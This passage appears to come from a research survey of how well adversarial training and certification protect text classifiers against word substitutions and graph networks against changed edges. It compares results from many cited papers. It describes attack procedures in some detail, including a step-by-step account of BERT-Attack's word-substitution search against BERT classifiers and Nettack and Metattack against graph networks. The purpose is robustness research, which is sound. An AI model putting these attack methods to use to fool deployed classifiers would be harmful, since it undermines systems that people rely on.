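*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) presents a method that certifies a ball around the embeddings of chosen words, using a better approximation of the products inside attention layers. The certificate covers a synonym only if the synonym's embedding lies inside the ball. Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested the method on small transformers and TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and still consider transformer verification to be at a very early stage.

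Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, refine the Lipschitz idea for small recurrent and convolutional networks. They bound how fast each output *i* can change with each input entry *j*, and how fast that rate can itself change. If *M* and *T* hold these two sets of bounds, a perturbation δ changes output *F*ᵢ by a limited amount:

$$|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)|\le\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

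Training then keeps *M* and *T* small. Bouri and colleagues report a certified robust accuracy of 90.7% on Yahoo Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic. However, they got this figure by attacking the network rather than evaluating the bound, so it is an upper limit on robustness. It also counts only questions the network classified correctly before the attack. The network was right on 63.3% of unaltered questions, so 90.7% corresponds to about 57% of all questions.

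For large language models, researchers have turned to randomised smoothing, which needs only the model's answers. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied it to GPT-3.5, already an old model. They cut each text down to its most informative words, made 1,000 versions with random words replaced by similar ones, and took the majority answer. A changed word should affect only the versions that keep it. If each version keeps 3 words out of 10, one changed word appears in 30% of versions and can shift each answer's share by at most 30 percentage points, so it cannot overturn an answer that leads by more than 60 points. The shares are estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

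On average, Wang and colleagues certified robustness to 1.58 changed words for short excerpts from film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for mathematics problems. These numbers count changes to the shortened text, so they don't cover an attack that alters which words are kept. The proof also assumes that two texts which differ only in hidden words become identical once those words are replaced. This may not hold if each replacement is a synonym of the word it hides, because changing the word may also change the synonym that replaces it.

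## Does training on perturbed embeddings protect text classifiers against changed words?

When a classifier is too large to certify, researchers usually test it by attacking it. They train it on perturbed embeddings, use a program to substitute words in the test texts, and count how often it still gives the right label. This training helps, sometimes a great deal, but the benefit varies with the attack, the dataset and the size of the perturbations.

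### How a substitution attack works

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, describe an attack that needs only the scores a classifier gives to each label.

1. Mask each word in turn and record how far the score of the correct label falls. The words with the largest falls matter most.
2. Take these words in order. For each, a copy of BERT that has not been trained on the task proposes substitutes that fit the context. If one of them changes the label, stop. Otherwise keep the substitute that lowers the correct score most and go on to the next word.

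On IMDB film reviews, this attack cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.9% to 11.4% while changing 4.4% of the words. An earlier attack, TextFooler, cut accuracy to 13.6% with a similar search that takes its substitutes from word vectors in which synonyms lie close together. A third attack, TextBugger, also misspells words.

Accuracy under attack is normally an upper limit on true robustness, but it can be too low if a substitution changes the text's meaning. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) gives an example in which TextFooler's rules allowed "unconvincing" to replace "compelling" in a favourable film review. A classifier that correctly changes its answer in such a case is counted as wrong.

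### FreeLB and SMART aimed at clean accuracy

Researchers first perturbed the embeddings of transformers to make them more accurate on unaltered text. Zhu and colleagues explicitly set security aside when they introduced FreeLB in 2019. Where Miyato and colleagues took one gradient step, FreeLB takes *K*:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}\right)$$

Here *g*ₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, α is the step size, and Π shortens the perturbation to length ε if it has grown longer. Ordinary multi-step training uses only the final perturbation. But each backward pass also yields the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost, so FreeLB trains on the average loss along the way:

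$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}L\big(f(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

where *X* holds the embeddings of the text. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8.

Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only in the embedding space. On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, they used 2,000 gradient steps to search for the largest rise in loss near each example. The median rise was 0.00030 after FreeLB and 0.00051 after ordinary training. Their adversary can make changes that no text edit could, so they call it "strictly stronger" than one that edits text. But a strictly stronger adversary would also have to be able to make every change that an edit can, and a small radius puts many substitute words out of reach.

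*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) applied VAT's penalty to the embeddings, with the KL divergence summed in both directions. Each embedding entry could move by at most 0.00001, so for a text of 50 tokens with 768 entries each, the whole perturbation is at most 0.002 long. SMART raised BERT's accuracy on RTE from 63.5% to 71.2%, but most of this gain didn't depend on the perturbations. The other half of the method, which limits how much each update changes the model's predictions, reached 70.8% without them.

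Jiang and colleagues tested robustness on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool earlier models. With ANLI as the only training data, their method raised accuracy from 51.9% to 56.9%. However, these questions were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker would search for weaknesses in the trained model.

### Longer perturbations gave more protection

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared eleven defences under the same attacks. The attacker could choose from up to 50 substitutes per word and change up to 30% of the words in AG News, a set of short news articles, or 10% in IMDB. The defender could not see the attacker's list of synonyms. These are some of the accuracies for BERT:

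| Training | AG News, unaltered | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| With attacked texts added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

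FreeLB therefore protected against real substitutions although its designers had not aimed for that. FreeLB++ is a variant by Li, Xu and colleagues that removes the limit ε. The number of steps then determines how long the perturbation can become:

$$\|\delta_t\|_2\le\|\delta_0\|_2+t\alpha$$

For example, with a step size of 0.1 and a radius of 0.2, a FreeLB perturbation reaches its limit after about two steps. Ten steps without a limit could cover a distance of 1. Li, Xu and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

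When they increased the perturbation radius on AG News from 0.01, a typical setting, to 0.1 and then 1, FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5% to 36.1% and then 45.8%. Removing the limit gave the same result as a radius of 1, presumably because no perturbation grew that long. Under BERT-Attack, however, FreeLB's accuracy did not improve, going from 43.6% to 40.0% and then 42.5%. When the model trained on only the final perturbation, a larger radius helped under both attacks, raising accuracy from 21.8% to 45.2% under TextFooler and from 31.5% to 45.3% under BERT-Attack.

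Adding more steps eventually lowered accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered text peaked at 5 steps, and accuracy under attack peaked at 30 for FreeLB++ and at 10 for the version that trains on the final perturbation. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that very long perturbations produce examples that no longer resemble the original text. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) show this happening to a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods in *SemRoDe*. After about 30 large steps, the embedding of "already" had moved to "strong", and those of "out on" to "partners love". Each step follows the gradient towards higher loss, which need not lead to synonyms.

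### One step and more epochs

Thirty steps make training slow, and Yang, Liu and He (2024) argue in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* that most of them are unnecessary. They compared perturbations from one gradient step with perturbations from several, and found that more than 90% of the entries had the same sign, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the same review, between 77% and 97% of the signs also matched in successive epochs, or passes through the training data.

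Their method, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), therefore takes a single step. It starts from a small random perturbation whose signs come from the previous epoch. Each example needs two backward passes per epoch, one for the perturbation and one for the parameters. Five-step training needs six, so FAT can run for 30 epochs in the time that five-step training takes for 10. These are the accuracies under attack, including results for QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question:

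| Training | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | QNLI, TextFooler | QNLI, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5% | 20.3% | 20.5% | 6.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Five steps | 26.3% | 21.3% | 37.2% | 32.8% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| FAT, random signs | 67.3% | 49.8% | 60.8% | 48.6% | 44.8% | 28.1% |
| FAT | 70.8% | 55.1% | 62.3% | 48.0% | 48.3% | 33.0% |

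Accuracy on unaltered text stayed within about half a point of ordinary training. Reusing the signs added at most about 5 points, so most of the gain has another source. That larger share may come from the longer training as much as from the single step, because the two methods ran for different numbers of epochs. Yang, Liu and He also copied the first two rows from an earlier paper. The five-step result on IMDB looks weak compared with the benchmark of Li, Xu and colleagues, where multi-step training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 26.0%.

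FAT also improved accuracy under GBDA, an attack that uses the classifier's gradients to search for an adversarial distribution over texts. Accuracy rose from 0.4% to 46.8% on IMDB and from 0.4% to 26.5% on AG News. Testing with a gradient-based attack is useful because a defence can sometimes stop attacks that rely on scores merely by making the scores uninformative.

As with FreeLB++, there was a best length. Accuracy under TextFooler was highest at a radius of 0.2 and fell significantly at larger ones.

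### Matching a word change to a radius

In *PerturbScore*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) measured how large a perturbation must be to move the output of BERT classifiers as much as a given change of words does. They replaced up to 30 words in an IMDB review or 15 in an AG News article, either at random or with TextFooler, and recorded how far the classifier's output moved. They then increased the perturbation radius from zero in steps of 0.01, running projected gradient descent at each step, until a perturbation moved the output by nearly the same amount.

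The matching radius was usually small. On IMDB, it was at most 0.2 for 90% of the matched random changes and 55% of the matched TextFooler changes. FAT also worked best at a radius of about 0.2, though that may be a coincidence. A small perturbation can match a word change because gradient descent finds the most harmful direction, while much of the distance between a word and its substitute has little effect on the output. The two therefore match only in how much damage they do, and the perturbed vector may be far from the substitute's embedding. Li, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect doesn't make the two kinds of change equal.

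They also discarded 8% to 25% of the changes, depending on the dataset, attack and model, because they found no perturbation with a close enough effect.

For the rest, they trained a second network, PerturbScorer, to predict the matching radius from the text and its substitutes. They compared predictions with measurements using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the changes in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The network scored between 0.70 and 0.83, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for counting the changed words.

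The predictions transferred poorly. For random changes on IMDB, the correlation was 0.71 when the network had trained on the same kind of data, 0.58 when it had trained on TextFooler's changes, and 0.48 when it had trained on AG News. The last figure is slightly worse than the 0.49 from counting words. Training on a mixture of datasets helped, but the test data came from the same mixture.

FreeLB made the classifier more resistant to both changed words and perturbations, but their counts also suggest that resistance to perturbations grew more. For random word changes on AG News, the matching radius, which is the length of the perturbation that does as much damage as the word change, exceeded 0.3 in 3% of cases for ordinary BERT and 47% for BERT trained with FreeLB. A test in the embedding space would therefore exaggerate how much FreeLB improves robustness to changed words.

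### Training on real substitutions

The direct alternative is to run a substitution attack during training and add the altered texts to the data. Ivgi and Berant compared several ways of doing this with FreeLB. On IMDB, they attacked each classifier with TextFooler's search and a stronger search of their own, which can go back and try another substitution when one leads nowhere:

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
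|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | 1× |
| FreeLB | 62.5% | 1.8× |
| 8 random altered versions of each review | 60.9% | 8.0× |
| Attack once, then retrain | 54.3% | 60.0× |
| Attack at every training step | 78.9% | 270.7× |

If ordinary training takes an hour, attacking at every step takes more than 11 days. FreeLB takes under two hours and gave more than half as much improvement. It did less well on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where it raised accuracy under attack from 50.0% to 55.8%. Training on random altered versions raised it to 61.3%, and training with attacks at every step raised it to 68.7%. Ivgi and Berant used the original FreeLB, so longer perturbations might have narrowed the gap.

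Changes in meaning can't explain much of the difference. Ivgi and Berant let the attacker change at most a tenth of the words and rejected substitutes that a language model scored as implausible. Graduate students correctly labeled 98% of the original IMDB reviews and 96% of the attacked versions.

Training on real substitutions also requires the defender to guess which substitutes the attacker will use, while FreeLB++ needs no list of synonyms. Li, Xu and colleagues tested three defences that rely on such a list. When the defences used the attacker's own list, their accuracies under TextFooler on AG News were 46.6%, 44.9% and 39.0%. With a different list, they fell to 31.8%, 28.7% and 28.2%, even though the lists overlapped considerably. Two of these defences train on the region enclosed by a word's synonyms in the embedding space. This region fits the set of embeddings the attacker can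 reach more closely than a ball does, but only if the list matches the attacker's.

### Bringing clean and attacked representations together

SemRoDe, the method of Formento and colleagues, uses real substitutions at a lower cost. They attack 10% of the training texts once, before training. Then they train the model to produce similar representations for clean and attacked texts at the layer just before the final classifier. They measure the difference between the two groups by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

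$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(h,h')]+\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(h,a)]$$

Here *h* and *h*′ represent clean texts, *a* and *a*′ represent attacked texts, and *k* is a similarity score that is 1 for identical vectors and near 0 for distant ones. The MMD is zero when the two groups have the same distribution. Because the MMD compares groups and ignores labels, training to reduce it could also move the representation of an attacked positive review towards those of clean negative ones. Formento and colleagues name this as a limitation.

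They tested BERT on short film reviews. The training times include the time needed to generate the attacked texts:

| Training | Unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 13.8% | 32.6% | 1× |
| With TextFooler's texts added | 85.6% | 11.8% | 31.6% | 2.4× |
| FreeLB++ | 84.2% | 16.4% | 32.4% | 12.7× |
| SemRoDe, with TextFooler's texts | 85.8% | 39.0% | 44.6% | 3.4× |

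SemRoDe also protected against BERT-Attack, which takes its substitute words from a different source. Adding the same attacked texts as ordinary training data did not help, so the gain comes from aligning the representations.

FreeLB++ barely helped here, although it produced large gains in the 2021 benchmark. In a short review, one or two words may express the whole opinion, which could make substitutions harder to defend against, but differences in the training and attack settings may also matter.

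Formento and colleagues expect SemRoDe to lack robustness to embedding perturbations that don't match any word, since the model never trains on them. They accept this because they don't expect attackers to have access to the embeddings. If they are right, a test with perturbed embeddings would underestimate SemRoDe's robustness to changed words, just as it overestimates FreeLB's.

### Which changes can a perturbation represent?

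An embedding perturbation can't change the length of a text. If a text has *n* tokens whose embeddings have *d* entries each, the perturbation is also an *n* by *d* matrix. It can represent replacing one token with another if the radius is large enough, but not inserting or deleting a word, or paraphrasing with a different number of tokens. It also can't represent some single-word substitutions, because BERT splits rare words into several tokens. Ivgi and Berant point out that gradient methods can't swap words that split into different numbers of tokens.

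Among the substitutions that remain, perturbations should cover a word's near neighbours best, and some recent tests allow only these. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) trains small classifiers with a simpler form of the bound used in *S-GBT*. It reports a certified robust accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB, about 16.7 points above interval bound propagation. But both papers define a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a set distance in the embedding space, which favours any method that makes a classifier stable over short distances.

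BERT-Attack chooses replacement words that fit the context, and these may be further from the original words in embedding space. This could explain why FreeLB++ did no better than FreeLB against BERT-Attack on AG News, though it did much better on IMDB.

The protection extends to some changes that no perturbation can represent. Misspelling a word often splits it into more tokens, yet FreeLB++ raised accuracy on AG News from 23.5% to 55.9% under TextBugger, whose changes include misspellings. The training may make a classifier depend less on any single word, which could also help against inserted sentences and paraphrases, but none of these experiments tested either.

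## Does training on perturbed node representations protect against changed edges?

Training on perturbed node representations has given graph networks only modest protection against changed edges, probably even less than the tests indicate. Training on real edge changes has worked much better, but only since researchers corrected how they train and test the networks.

### A graph convolution in one formula

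A graph neural network has an encoder, unlike DeepWalk, to which Quanyu Dai and colleagues added adversarial training. When an edge changes, the network recomputes its node vectors in one pass with its existing weights. An attacker can therefore affect the predictions by changing edges after training.

Most of the research uses the graph convolutional network (GCN). Each node starts with a list of features, such as the words that occur in a scientific paper, and each layer computes

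$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\big(\hat A\,H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\big),\qquad \hat A_{ij}=\frac{\tilde A_{ij}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}$$

Row *i* of *H*⁽ˡ⁾ is the vector of node *i* at layer *l*, and *H*⁽⁰⁾ is the table of input features, *X*. *Ã*ᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins nodes *i* and *j* or if *i* = *j*, and 0 otherwise. *d̃*ᵢ is the number of neighbours of node *i*, counting itself. *W*⁽ˡ⁾ holds the learned weights, and σ is usually a ReLU. Each layer takes a weighted sum over a node and its neighbours and transforms the result. After two layers, the usual depth, a prediction depends on every node within two steps.

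### What the attacks change

A structure attack adds or deletes edges by switching entries of *Ã* between 0 and 1. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, Hanjun Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose which edges to add or delete.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, an attack that usually targets one node. It changes edges and features one at a time, each time choosing the change that does the most harm in a simplified GCN without the ReLU. It preserves some of the graph's statistics to make the changes harder to notice. Zügner and colleagues found that the altered graphs also caused errors in other kinds of network.

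Metattack, a later attack by Zügner and Günnemann, corrupts the graph before training to lower accuracy on the whole test set. It uses the gradient through all the training steps to estimate how changing each edge would affect the trained network, flips the most harmful edge, and repeats.

The two kinds of attack differ in which graph the network learns from:

$$\max_{A'}\;L\big(f_\theta(A',X),\,y\big)\qquad\text{with}\quad \theta=\mathrm{train}(A)\;\;\text{or}\;\;\theta=\mathrm{train}(A')$$

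In a test-time attack, also called evasion, the network has trained on the clean graph *A* and its weights stay fixed. For example, a spam site attacks at test time if it buys links after a search engine has trained its classifier. In a poisoning attack, such as those on DeepWalk, the attacker's changes to the links also affect the weights. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) describes test-time attacks as easier to carry out, because the model doesn't change while the attacker searches.

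### Where the continuous defences put their perturbation

The first continuous defences perturb the input features. *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Deng, Dong and Zhu, 2019) applies the VAT penalty to these features. A node's prediction also depends on its neighbours' features, so perturbations of nearby nodes interfere with each other. One version of the method (BVAT) therefore perturbs only nodes that are far apart, while another optimises the perturbations of all nodes together. Deng and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy when few nodes have labels, and they tested the method in that setting.

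*Graph Adversarial Training* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same interference. Small perturbations of several neighbours can add up at the node they share, so graph networks may be more sensitive to perturbations than image classifiers. The paper's method, GraphAT, trains the network to stop perturbations from spreading along edges.

FLAG, short for Free Large-scale Adversarial Augmentation on Graphs, takes several gradient steps on the features and treats the results as extra training data. It is mainly meant to improve accuracy on clean graphs. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, FLAG raised a GCN's accuracy from 64.6% to 66.5% on Chameleon, a graph of web pages, but lowered it from 76.7% to 75.5% on Citeseer. In the same tests, GraphAT raised accuracy on Citeseer but lowered it from 50.7% to 27.9%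 on Squirrel, a graph in which linked nodes often belong to different classes.

Jin and Zhang (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks*, moved the perturbation to the first hidden layer, *H*⁽¹⁾, to avoid generating an altered graph at every training step. They tested the result with Nettack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, argues that perturbing this layer should stand in for changing edges because the hidden vectors are continuous and already combine the features with the structure of the graph. *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training* (2021) relies on the same argument, although its aim is to make a network's decisions easier to explain.

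### Can a hidden perturbation stand in for an edge?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues put the argument into algebra. If the attacker changes *Â* by Δ, the first layer computes, before the ReLU,

$$(\hat A+\Delta)XW=\hat AXW+\Delta XW$$

so the edge change has the same effect on this layer as adding *r* = Δ*XW* to the hidden vectors. They conclude that perturbing edges is a special case of perturbing hidden vectors. They discuss only dropped edges, but the identity also holds for added ones.

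The identity shows that a matching *r* exists, but not that it lies within the radius used in training, which the containment argument requires for protection. The identity also covers only one layer. The second layer uses *Â* again, so the attacker's edge affects that layer directly too, and a perturbation that exactly reproduces the edge's effect on *H*⁽¹⁾ omits this second effect.

A simpler network that takes the plain mean over a node and its neighbours shows why the radius is hard to choose. Suppose that a node and its only neighbour both have the value 1. A new neighbour with the value −5 moves the mean from 1 to −1. If the mean covers 20 values of 1 instead, the same edge moves it only to 0.71. In general, adding a value *v* to *n* values with mean *m* moves the mean by

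$$\frac{v-m}{n+1}$$

No single radius fits both nodes when the attacker can add one edge to each. A radius of 0.29 covers the change that the new edge causes at the second node, but only a seventh of the change at the first. A radius of 2 covers both changes, but it also allows a mean of −1 at the second node, which would take ten such edges.

The mismatch is smaller if the attacker's budget grows with the number of neighbours, as it does in many experiments. An attacker who can double a node's edges could add 19 to the second node, which would move its mean to −1.92. The two shifts would then be 2 and 2.92, so one radius could roughly fit both. In a GCN, the square roots in *Â* also reduce the difference between the nodes. The new neighbour's own contribution is about 2.6 times as large at the first node as at the second, compared with seven times for a plain mean.

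Giving all nodes one shared limit, and letting the adversary divide it up, creates a different problem. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, calculated the feature perturbation that changes the output of a GCN most when the ReLUs are left out and the total squared length is at most γ:

$$\Delta X^{*}=\sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{s\,w_1^{\top}}{\|s\|_2},\qquad s_i=\sqrt{\tilde d_i}$$

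Here *w*₁ is the direction in feature space to which the learned weights respond most. Every node moves along this direction by a distance proportional to the square root of its number of neighbours, so a node with *d̃* = 20 moves about 3.2 times as far as one with *d̃* = 2. The way the perturbation is divided among nodes doesn't depend on the number of layers, so this also holds when the first hidden layer is perturbed. A single new edge, however, has more effect on the node with fewer neighbours.

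Mafi and colleagues also trained networks to resist this perturbation. Accuracy under their own attack rose from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on Pubmed, a graph of medical papers. They didn't test the defence against other attacks, and they left changed edges as an open problem.

A new edge also moves several nodes' hidden vectors at once. Suppose it joins a node with five neighbours to one with eight, and they have no neighbours in common. The edge adds a scaled copy of each node's transformed features to the other's hidden vector. It also increases both nodes' neighbour counts, which changes the weights in *Â* for the 13 nodes around them. One edge therefore moves 15 hidden vectors in a fixed pattern. An adversary in the hidden layer can choose a direction for each vector separately, so it can produce combinations that no edge would produce.

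Attackers who search in the hidden layer still have to turn what they find into a graph they could build. *AHSG* (2024) describes an attack that first finds harmful hidden vectors and then maps them back to such a graph in a separate step.

### A comparison under two edge attacks

Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*, compared feature and hidden perturbations with a method of their own, spectral adversarial training (SAT). SAT perturbs a compressed description of the graph:

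$$\hat A\approx U\Lambda U^{\top}$$

The matrix Λ holds the largest eigenvalues of *Â*, which on most graphs means 30 out of more than 2,000, and *U* holds their eigenvectors. The adversary takes one gradient step on *U* and one on Λ. Changing an eigenvector alters many connections together, which is closer to an edge change than moving each node separately is. But the altered matrix has fractional connections between almost all pairs of nodes, so it doesn't correspond to a real graph either.

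The researchers attacked 1,000 test nodes in each graph after training. For each node, the attacker could change as many edges as the node had. One attack was Nettack and the other was projected gradient descent (PGD), which treats each possible edge change as a number between 0 and 1 during the search and then converts these numbers into real changes. The table shows the percentage of target nodes that each network still classified correctly:

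| Training | Nettack, Cora | Nettack, Citeseer | Nettack, Pubmed | PGD, Cora | PGD, Citeseer | PGD, Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 5.3% | 6.3% | 3.4% | 7.0% | 7.4% | 4.6% |
| Features perturbed (BVAT) | 12.3% | 10.9% | 9.6% | 23.6% | 28.3% | 15.7% |
| Features perturbed (GraphAT) | 10.4% | 10.7% | 9.3% | 20.7% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| First hidden layer perturbed | 6.7% | 6.0% | 4.4% | 18.8% | 25.4% | 14.7% |
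| Edges changed by PGD | 10.1% | 11.0% | 8.6% | 45.2% | 53.5% | 62.3% |
| SAT, compression only | 66.5% | 65.1% | 77.0% | 56.1% | 61.4% | 69.6% |
| SAT | 69.5% | 67.1% | 82.0% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 75.8% |

Perturbing the hidden layer made almost no difference under Nettack and did worse than perturbing the features in every column. If hidden vectors were a better stand-in for edges than features are, one would expect the opposite. Li, Peng and colleagues conclude that the hidden-layer method is ineffective against changed edges, which is a little too strong. Accuracy under PGD rose by 10 to 18 points on these graphs, although three quarters or more of the target nodes were still misclassified.

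They attribute the continuous methods' shortcomings to treating nodes as independent, but the size of the perturbations may matter as much. They tried scales from 0.01 to 0.1 for these methods, while the attacker could double a node's number of neighbours. They don't report how far the attack moved the hidden vectors, so the attacked vectors may have been far outside the region the network was trained on.

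SAT looks far better, but most of its advantage comes from compressing the graph, not from adversarial training. Compression alone accounts for 61 of the 64 points SAT gained over an ordinary GCN under Nettack on Cora, and for 49 of the 63 points under PGD. The perturbations did more for accuracy on the unaltered graph. Compression lowered it from 86.6% to 78.3%, and training on the perturbed spectrum brought it back up to 84.7%.

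The researchers were testing their own method. They computed both attacks on an ordinary GCN, then tested every network on the altered graphs. The results therefore show which defences resist changes designed for a different model, but an attacker who knows about the compression might choose other edges.

### Attackers who know the defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. They chose seven well-known defences from the 49 they surveyed and designed an adaptive attack for each, one that takes the defence into account. On average, measured robustness was 40% lower under the adaptive attacks than under attacks designed for an ordinary GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN tuned with equal care.

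One of the seven was SVD-GCN, which compresses the table of edges in much the same way as SAT. Compression filters out most of the edges that Nettack adds, but it keeps changes that line up with the leading eigenvectors. The adaptive attack therefore weights each possible edge by how well it would survive compression, and it often adds links to nodes that already have many. On Cora ML, a version of the Cora graph, changing 2% of the edges (about 100) cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. The researchers had a first working version of the attack after about three days.

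SAT may have the same weakness, although its extra training could make it harder to exploit. Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training, so their results don't cover networks trained on perturbed features or hidden layers. They left it out because attacking it during training would have taken a lot of computation, and because they considered it an unsolved problem whose reported gains came from other techniques. Their results do show that a defence can score well against Nettack and fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

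### Networks that had already seen the test nodes

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) found another problem with the earlier experiments. Researchers normally use transductive learning, which means they train on the whole graph, including the test nodes and their edges, and hide only the test labels. A trivial defence against a test-time attack is then to store the clean graph during training and use it in place of whatever graph arrives later. This defence is perfectly robust because the predictions never change, but it would be useless on a graph that had really grown.

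Networks can benefit from part of this loophole without storing anything. Earlier studies often combined adversarial training with self-training, in which one network predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second network trains on those predictions. The predictions include labels for the test nodes, computed from the clean graph. Gosch and colleagues tested the two techniques separately on Cora and found that most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adversarial training alone sometimes made the network less robust.

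As an extreme case, they also trained a more flexible network against an adversary who could change as many edges as the graph contained. The network's accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attacks because it had learned to ignore the edges and memorised which features went with which guessed label.

BVAT, GraphAT, Jin and Zhang's method and SAT were all tested in transductive experiments of this kind. The comparison by Li, Peng and colleagues doesn't show how much each method benefited from that setting. But the virtual labels in BVAT and GraphAT are also predictions on the clean graph, and they can include the test nodes. This may partly explain why these two methods did better than perturbing the hidden layer.

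### Training on real edge changes

To close the loophole, Gosch and colleagues removed the test nodes from the training graph and added them back only for the test. This inductive setting let them measure what adversarial training on real edges achieves. They also made two other changes.

The first was a more flexible network. A GCN always combines neighbours in the same way, so training can't do much to reduce the influence of a suspicious part of the neighbourhood. They used GPRGNN, which first computes a vector for each node from its own features alone and then mixes these vectors over increasing distances:

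$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat A^{k}H\Big)$$

Here *H* holds the vectors computed from the features, and *Â*ᵏ combines the vectors of nodes reachable in *k* steps. The network learns the weights γₖ. If the adversary's edges mostly corrupt the information from nodes at one distance, the network can learn to rely more on other distances or on the node's own features.

The second change was a limit on how many edges the adversary can change at each node. Earlier adversaries had only a limit for the whole graph, and 5% of the edges is enough to replace every neighbour of many nodes, since most nodes have only one or two. Such a node may no longer belong to its original class, and training on many of them taught GPRGNN to almost ignore the graph. Gosch and colleagues let the adversary change at most half as many edges as a node has. At each training step, their attack works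 as follows:

1. Pick a random block of possible edge changes and treat each as a number between 0 and 1.
2. Take a gradient step that raises the network's loss.
3. Go through the changes from largest to smallest, and keep each one only if neither the limit for the graph nor the limits for its two nodes have run out.
4. Repeat with a partly new block, then turn the remaining numbers into real edge changes.

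They tested each network with an attack computed on that network, which could change up to 25% as many edges as the test nodes had, within the same limits per node. The table shows accuracy under this attack:

| Graph | GCN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, trained on edge changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.9% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Citeseer | 45.3% | 50.8% | 70.1% |
| Pubmed | 52.8% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
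| WikiCS (Wikipedia pages) | 35.4% | 49.7% | 62.8% |
| Squirrel | 15.8% | 28.4% | 33.8% |

Both the network and the training mattered. On Citeseer, training on edge changes improved a GCN by 10.9 points and GPRGNN by 19.3. The trained GPRGNN also classified 73.7% of nodes correctly on the unaltered graph, slightly more than the ordinary GCN's 72.0%. On Squirrel, robustness came with lower accuracy on the unaltered graph, 37.8% compared with 42.0% for the GCN.

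Gosch and colleagues also computed certificates by randomised smoothing, which uses many randomly altered copies of each graph. On Citeseer, they certified correct answers for 69.1% of nodes against any three added edges and 69.8% against any five deleted edges. The figures were 44.1% and 46.1% for GPRGNN with ordinary training, and 1.7% and 4.8% for the GCN.

The protection still depends on which changes the adversary makes in training. On Citeseer, a GPRGNN trained with limits on the changes at each node did 1.6 points better than one trained without them when the test attack also had such limits, and 3.4 points worse when it didn't. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they fit the much larger gap that Li, Peng and colleagues found when they trained a GCN on PGD's edge changes and then attacked it with Nettack.

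Gosch and colleagues didn't train any network on perturbed features or hidden vectors, so their experiments don't show how those methods would perform under adaptive attacks on unseen nodes. The direction of a hidden perturbation seems to affect clean accuracy less for graphs than it did for images and text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues perturbed hidden layers in 21 combinations of network and graph. Random noise gave better accuracy in 11 and adversarial perturbations in 10, so much of the benefit may come from ordinary regularisation.

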